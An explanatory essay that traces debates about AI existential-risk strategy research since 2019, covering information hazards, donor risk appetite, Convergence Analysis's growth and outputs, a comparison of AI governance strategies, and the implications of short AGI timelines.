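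Kristoffersson said a lively discussion needed about ten active people. His ideal was several semi-independent teams that explored different questions but kept in touch enough to learn from each other and coordinate. On the hazards of public discussion, he argued that if people could discuss Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in public, they could also discuss the harmless parts of strategy.

The researcher Jan Kulveit took the opposite view in *All of Jan Kulveit's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong's archive of his comments. He wrote that public strategy work probably has negative expected value, because "if it is good, it will run into infohazards" and if it is bad, it will create confusion. He expected prudent funders not to want a parallel public discussion.

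This argument names a cost for good work and a cost for bad work but leaves out the benefit of good work. Let q be the chance that a piece of public strategy research is good, B its benefit if it is, H the expected harm from its hazards, and C the cost of confusion if it is bad. The expected value of publishing is then

q(B − H) − (1 − q)C

With invented values of q = 0.3, B = 10, H = 2 and C = 1, this comes to 1.7. Raising H to 9 lowers it to −0.4. So Kulveit's conclusion holds only if the hazards cancel most of the benefit of good work, or if bad work is very common or very confusing. He said that in his experience there are hazards, but he didn't estimate their size.

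Rozendal called it a very strong claim that good strategy research always carries information hazards. He cited Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* and the paper on the unilateralist's curse as counterexamples, since both were public and he thought both had positive expected value. He also asked which hazards Kulveit had in mind, such as informing hostile actors or attracting bad press.

Kulveit didn't specify any. He replied that it depended on what Rozendal meant by public. He thought a good public research process would run into hazards, but a non-public process could still produce good public results, and he doubted that public discussion had led to Drexler's work. This is a considerable retreat from his first comment, since it allows strategists to publish their results. It doesn't affect the call for more strategy research or the case for publishing finished papers. It does count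 against the advice to put provisional ideas in public venues, because that makes the research process itself public.

Another commenter was "very confused" that the authors wanted the research done publicly and seemed to think nobody was doing it privately. Someone else asked what successful private strategy research would look like from outside. Few people or groups seemed to be doing unusually well, which suggested the private work either didn't exist or was failing. That inference is weak, because a private group that talked a government out of a bad policy might leave no visible trace.

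Kristoffersson replied that the post made neither claim. The authors had asked researchers to share more except where sharing could do harm, and had called for more strategy research without denying that some was happening in private. Convergence was prioritising research on how to handle information hazards. Kristoffersson's reading of the advice to researchers is fair, since that advice includes the exception for hazards. The advice to organisations doesn't repeat the exception, so a reader could easily have thought the authors were recommending something stronger.

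The confused commenter was glad to hear it but still worried about attention hazards, and thought these were the main way strategy research might increase risk. An attention hazard is a kind of information hazard. Retraice's podcast notes *Re112* (2023) explain that drawing attention to dangerous information can increase risk. For example, a strategist who uses only published papers to rank the most neglected threats may save an attacker a long search. The commenter declined to go into more detail in public, which was consistent with this worry but left other readers unable to judge how large the danger was.

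Sharing only what is safe works if researchers can tell what is safe, but the unilateralist's curse means that even occasional mistakes can make a leak likely. Suppose ten researchers independently have the same hazardous idea, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for harmless and publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A researcher can reduce this risk by asking others before posting. Davidmanheim gave similar advice in an unrelated discussion, suggesting that people with ideas about political strategy or coordination should probably ask for feedback privately before posting them on LessWrong.

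The dispute is mostly about how much private work existed, how often good strategic ideas are dangerous, and whether public discussion can produce good ones. These are factual questions, and someone with access to the private groups could have investigated all of them, but nobody in the thread offered data. Even Kulveit's main claim is factual, since it is an estimate of expected value.

Even with better data, some people would still disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose everyone agrees that publishing a set of essays has a 99% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 1% chance of doing 50 units of harm. The expected value is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, so someone who considers only expected value would publish. A more cautious person might refuse, because nobody can withdraw an idea once it has spread. Kristoffersson leaned towards openness when he defended a planned unconference, a meeting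 where participants set the agenda, on AI and existential risk strategy. He expected no particular downside, since similar discussions already took place at effective altruism conferences, and argued that people should work out which subjects to discuss rather than avoid discussion. He also passed on a report that experts had mixed reactions to a proposed strategy version of AI Safety Camp, where novices generally run the teams.

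### Should large donors back strange projects?

One commenter, who posted on both forums, thought that donors had trouble evaluating work in such abstract fields and so tended to fund clear philosophical arguments. As a result, society would, on average, prepare only for dangers that many people could understand. The commenter proposed that donors fund stranger, higher-variance projects the more money they had. A small donor understandably doesn't want every grant to fail, but a foundation with $10 billion has to spend $500 million to $1 billion a year just to stop growing, and could put a million here and there into ideas that most people think are crazy.

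A large budget makes variance easier to bear. If each strange project independently has a 2% chance of success, a donor who funds ten has an 18% chance of at least one success, while a donor who funds a hundred has an 87% chance. The average return per project is the same for both.

Someone replied that the advice holds only if the average effect is positive, and that nobody had given a reason to think it was. This is correct, and it matters more for existential risk than for start-ups, because an investor can lose only the money invested, while a project that spreads a dangerous idea can do harm far beyond the resources put into it. After a short argument about whether the same ignorance also counts against doing nothing, the person who had raised that point agreed that the average effect could be positive or negative depending on the case.

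Whether the average is positive is a factual question, and donors can disagree about it regardless of their appetite for risk. That appetite matters once they think the average is positive and must decide how many failures they can tolerate. Donors can also improve the average by attaching conditions to a grant. A strategy group that works in private and has outsiders review its results before publication is less likely to spread a hazard or cause confusion, so a failure is more likely to lose only the grant money, which is the assumption behind hits-based giving. But the group would miss the wider feedback that Rozendal hoped to get from public discussion.

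## What strategy research produced after 2019

Convergence was tiny when Daniel challenged it to prove him wrong within a few years. In 2020 Shovelain and Kristoffersson were its only full-time members, and a few others, including Michael Aird, worked for it part-time. It spent $50,000 in 2019 and $13,000 in 2020, and planned to spend about $30,000 in 2021. AI Impacts, another small group, spent about $300,000 in 2020 studying how AI may develop. A group as small as Convergence can't show how much a well-funded field would have found. But Convergence wasn't actively looking for donations at the end of 2020, even though it had advised donors to fund more strategy research.

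### Crucial questions for longtermists

In *Crucial questions for longtermists*, written for Convergence Analysis in 2020, Aird collected questions whose answers might be crucial considerations. He placed the collection at the strategy level of the 2019 scheme, took longtermism as given and mostly set ethics aside. The topics include AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons, totalitarianism and recovery from collapse. Aird broke each large question into smaller ones. For example, the best time to donate depends on how much influence donors will have over the future at different dates, which depends on how neglected longtermist causes will be.

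Aird favoured questions that longtermists disagreed on or that some of them hadn't noticed. Two people who backed different strategies could then trace their disagreement to a particular belief.

In the comments under the post by Rozendal and colleagues, Kristoffersson had said he was considering a research agenda and a list of concrete projects. Aird called his collection "a kind of research agenda", which is roughly accurate. Newcomers can use it to learn what the open questions are, but Aird didn't rank them, estimate which ones anyone could answer, or say which ones Convergence would take on. He left the answers to future work, along with surveys of experts' beliefs and models that would let readers enter their own estimates. Convergence published a more conventional agenda in April 2024, but it covered only AI.

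One of Aird's questions was how often people had discovered new risks, interventions and causes in the past, and how that rate was changing. A falling rate would have supported Daniel's pessimism about finding more, but Aird didn't try to answer the question.

### The relaunch

Convergence expanded its team between 2021 and 2023. In 2023 it spent $284,500 on existential risk strategy, $113,600 on modelling cooperation between AI developers and $86,400 on defences against pandemics, according to *Convergence Analysis*, Impala's summary of the organisation's tax filing.

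In March 2024, Convergence Analysis relaunched as an institute for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It gave shorter timelines as one reason, and planned to start with scenarios in which such AI arrives in less than 15 years. It set up three programmes, on scenarios, governance and public awareness.

According to its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, published in March 2025, Convergence Analysis had nine staff and a 2024 budget of $950,000, nineteen times its spending in 2019. It published 20 articles in 2024. The relaunch also narrowed the institute's research. None of the outputs in the review deals with how to divide resources among existential risks, the 2019 post's example of strategy research.

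The outputs fit the post's classes fairly well. The clearest example of strategy research is the work on "theories of victory", which are accounts of how the world could reach a state where existential risk from AI is negligible, at least for long enough to plan carefully. Convergence described three in June 2024: an international moratorium, oversight by a dominant "AI Leviathan", and faster development of defensive technology. One commenter objected that military theories of victory come from studying past failures in war, and that there is no such record for AI. In *The Manhattan Trap* (January 2025), Convergence argued that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous.

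A report on model registries, which would require developers to register advanced AI models with a government, is tactics research. So is a study of a similar register for AI chips. The reports on AI timelines and a survey of AI regulation in the US, China and the EU count as informing research. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (2024) is closest to improvement research, since it recommends judging strategies across several plausible futures, as a method to complement forecasting.

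The review individually describes 18 articles and reports from 2024, not counting a handbook. Only two of them set out or compare overall plans for AI, and a third pairs four scenarios with suitable responses. The institute was founded to do strategy research, but most of its work that year falls outside the narrow definition of the term. Much of that work does meet the broad definition.

Convergence Analysis says that its advice informed a rule on reporting by AI developers proposed by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes language it recommended. It also says that its chip proposal led to a collaboration on a registry plan that reached a committee of the US House of Representatives, where it was tabled. Convergence Analysis made these claims while raising money, and it had warned in 2019 that the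 effects of research are hard to trace.

Even taken at face value, Convergence's claims of influence are for its tactical work on registries and chips, whereas for the theories of victory it reports warm feedback from peers and good engagement online. The idea for the registries report came from researchers who noticed the gap while surveying existing regulation, not from a strategy paper. That is close to the process Daniel had described, in which people learn what matters by looking at particulars.

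### Comparing three strategies for AI

The second of the two articles on overall plans comes closest to what Convergence asked for in its 2019 post. In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) asked which of three approaches would best prevent catastrophe while keeping the benefits of AI. Under cooperative development, countries build transformative AI while working together on the risks. Under strategic advantage, one country or alliance tries to stay ahead of its rivals. Under a global moratorium, everyone stops developing transformative AI.

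They compared the approaches under different assumptions about how long transformative AI will take to arrive and how hard alignment (making AI systems reliably do what their designers want) is. They also considered how risky and how achievable each approach is in itself, and how the world might move from one to another.

| Strategy | Conditions that favour it | Risk and feasibility |
|---|---|---|
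| Cooperative development | Longer timelines and easier alignment | Least risky in itself, and the most flexible |
| Strategic advantage | Shorter timelines or moderately hard alignment, especially if cooperation is unlikely | Riskiest in itself |
| Global moratorium | Very hard alignment or extremely short timelines | Hardest to achieve |

A LessWrong commenter thought this was too favourable to the two strategies that continue building AI. The commenter argued that if misaligned AI is far worse than a delay, even a modest chance that alignment is hard should favour a moratorium, unless the moratorium might permanently prevent good AI.

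Some invented numbers show how strong this objection is. Suppose building transformative AI is worth +100 if alignment is easy and −1,000 if it is hard, while a moratorium is worth +50 either way. If h is the chance that alignment is hard, building is worth

100(1 − h) − 1,000h = 100 − 1,100h

and the moratorium is better once h exceeds about 4.5%.

But nobody can simply choose a moratorium. Suppose h is 10%, so that building is worth −10. An attempted moratorium holds with probability v. Otherwise it collapses, everyone builds anyway, and the failed attempt has cost c in wasted effort and lost trust. The attempt is worth making if

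60v > (1 − v)c

A one-in-seven chance of success is enough if c is 10, but the odds must be better than even if c is 60. The commenter's argument therefore requires an estimate of feasibility as well as of alignment difficulty, and SammyDMartin and colleagues rate the moratorium worst on feasibility.

A minister who reads the comparison still has to estimate timelines and alignment difficulty before choosing. The comparison is useful because two people who disagree about a moratorium can now find out whether their disagreement is about timelines, alignment or diplomacy. But this is less than Convergence Analysis hoped for in 2019, since both of the deciding estimates have to come from informing research.

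Some tactics research also addresses the moratorium option. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes terms for a halt to dangerous advances that would preserve access to current, safe applications. Such a detailed draft could help diplomats estimate v.

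### What happened to the vocabulary

Sam Clarke reused the 2019 terms in an overview of longtermist AI governance, published in January 2022. Clarke credited posts by Convergence, Dafoe and Luke Muehlhauser as inspiration, and ordered the field from strategy research through tactics research to policy development, advocacy and implementation.

Clarke defines the terms slightly differently. Strategy research identifies high-level goals for AI governance, and tactics research identifies plans for reaching them. The change is partly verbal, since strategic plans in the 2019 version already contained strategic goals, but it moves much of the planning from strategy research to tactics research. Clarke's example of tactics research is the Windfall Clause, a proposed commitment by AI companies to share extreme profits, which would serve the goals of reducing inequality and weakening the incentive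 to race.

Clarke also distinguished the level of a question from its breadth. How much computing power the human brain uses is a narrow question, but it counts as strategy research if the answer helps predict when transformative AI will arrive and so changes which goals make sense. Clarke thought narrow questions were often the better choice, especially for junior researchers, because they are more tractable. This view keeps the broad definition of strategy research but favors the kind of work Daniel wanted.

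Clarke guessed that around 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for the very long term. Strategy research was only part of their work. Clarke listed ten organisations doing strategy research, including OpenAI and DeepMind but not Convergence, which a commenter added.

*A summary of current work in AI governance* (2023) spread the scheme further by adopting Clarke's account of strategy research. By then, agreement about intermediate goals had reportedly grown, and much strategy work remained unpublished. Wei Dai had also heard in 2019 that much of this work was private, so the call to publish more had not changed the field's habits much.

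### Still looking for clarity

Muehlhauser led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he wrote that his team had struggled to find good grants since about 2015, partly because nobody knew which intermediate goals would clearly help. After hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans, he found very little agreement even on whether faster AI progress raises or lowers existential risk. Agreement might have declined over the previous few years, perhaps because there were more veterans.

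Muehlhauser's account supports the 2019 post on the importance of strategy research. A funder with plenty of money couldn't spend it well for lack of strategic clarity, which demonstrates the need better than anything in the post. His account favours Daniel's view on tractability, because he said that several people, including himself, had tried for years to provide clarity and that it wasn't clear they had achieved much.

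The research he did find informative included studies of AI timelines and of how AI performance grows with computing power, work on the semiconductor supply chain, and Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulated human minds. Apart from Hanson's book, most of this is data-heavy informing research. He advised would-be strategists to first study many subjects, talk to veterans and, ideally, work in both a government and a leading AI company. He said those without such experience could instead answer a narrow question set by someone who had it.

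Matthijs Maas agreed in July 2022 that the field still lacked clarity, and asked how much of it the field needed. He distinguished strategic clarity, a well-grounded model of the problem that yields a roadmap, from strategic consensus, where nearly everyone shares the same roadmap. Strategic coherence is weaker than consensus and requires only that groups following different roadmaps don't catastrophically interfere with one another. Maas thought a portfolio of clear but conflicting views might even be better than consensus, provided the groups stayed coherent.

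Maas's weaker condition, coherence, is a more realistic target than the 2019 post's six-part test, but it may still be hard to reach. A group that lobbies for an American lead in AI and a group that lobbies for a worldwide halt can each have a clear plan and still undo each other's work. Strategists are still needed to compare such plans and identify the conflicts.

### Who does the work now

Convergence had trouble paying for its expansion. It raised about $800,000 in 2024, of which $300,000 fulfilled earlier commitments and only $50,000 came from new individual donors. In March 2025 it projected a budget of $875,000 for the year and expected to run out of money in June. It needed another $440,000 to keep operating until December.

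Convergence Analysis did remain open after June. Its largest project in 2025 was on the economic consequences of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* announced a series of essays on taxation, redistribution and related reforms.

*AI Readiness Objectives for AGI Preparedness*, a funding request that Convergence posted on Manifund in early 2026, shows a much smaller operation, at least for this project. Convergence asked for $250,000 to finish a guide for governments built around nine objectives. Earlier donations had paid for about one full-time researcher for a year, and the project's money was expected to last until May 2026. The request doesn't include staff or budget figures for the whole organisation.

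The project is recognisably strategy research. Following its 2020 advice about packages, Convergence wants to map how interventions depend on and conflict with each other. For example, nationalising AI companies might secure democratic control but also make a slide into authoritarianism more likely. The team has consulted more than 30 experts, and says that US defence staff and officials at the Dutch and Korean AI safety institutes have asked for its results. Unlike the 2019 post, the project set tests of success in advance, such as use by at least three government institutes.

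Larger institutions have also entered the field. At RAND, an American policy research institute, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried to turn polarised arguments into concrete strategies in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) argued for a European preparedness plan in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a report with eleven authors. Among the smaller groups, the Center on Long-Term Risk used its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) to seek $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget for work on conflict and cooperation between powerful AI systems.

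No head count comparable to Clarke's seems to exist for 2026, but AI strategy research is clearly less neglected than it was in 2019. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, still says it works on neglected topics in AI strategy, and Convergence called its economic project highly neglected. Both groups depend on donors, which gives them a reason to describe their work as neglected.

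David Duvenaud, a Toronto computer scientist who helped run a workshop on life after AGI in July 2025, told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there". His remark suggests that six years of further work had left the main question open. It doesn't show how neglected the field was, because a crowded field can also fail to produce a plan.

Some people have drawn the opposite conclusion about priorities. A May 2025 series on AI governance included a post titled "Shift Resources to Advocacy Now". Forethought remains a research group but has moved partly in that direction. In its *2025 Fundraiser*, it said it wanted to ensure more systematically that its research leads to action, and quickly.

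### Short timelines

The 2019 post made an exception for short timelines, which favour acting on best guesses. That exception matters more now because people expect human-level AI much sooner. In a policy brief for Harvard's Ash Center, Lazar and Pascal reported that the people building the most advanced systems expected AGI in two to five years, and that even some prominent sceptics didn't rule it out within the decade. By January 2026 people were arguing about whether AGI already existed. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, rejected the claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI and called for clearer milestones.

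Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) still found timelines uncertain and the concept of AGI contested. They broadly agreed that the risks grow as systems reason better and become more autonomous, even before any single milestone is reached. This makes the 2019 condition harder to apply, since there may be no single date by which research has to be finished.

A rough calculation shows what shorter timelines mean for the choice of project. In the earlier worked example, a study with an even chance of success stopped being worthwhile once the chance of its coming too late passed one third. Suppose the dangerous event is equally likely to happen in any year, given that it hasn't happened yet, and that the median wait is M years. The chance that it happens before a study of d years has changed any decisions is

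1 − 2^(−d/M)

This reaches one third when d is about 0.58M. If the median is 30 years, a research programme can take over 17 years to pay off. If the median is 10 years, the programme has just under six years, and if it is three years, the programme has about 21 months, including the time needed to persuade people.

Short timelines rule out the slow foundational research that Kristoffersson defended in 2019, but leave time for studies that take months. Convergence Analysis seems to have reached a similar view. In 2025 it thought AGI might well arrive within five years, and warned that ordinary academic research, advocacy and think-tank work might no longer be effective on such a short timeline. It had begun exploratory research on what to do instead.

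Funders also need a best guess before they can act on one. SammyDMartin and colleagues argue that short timelines make strategic advantage more attractive, while extremely short ones may make a moratorium necessary. Two donors who both expect AGI within three years could therefore fund opposing campaigns. If they could learn from a six-month study how hard alignment is likely to be, they would do better to fund the study first. If they couldn't, they would lose a sixth of their remaining time and learn nothing.
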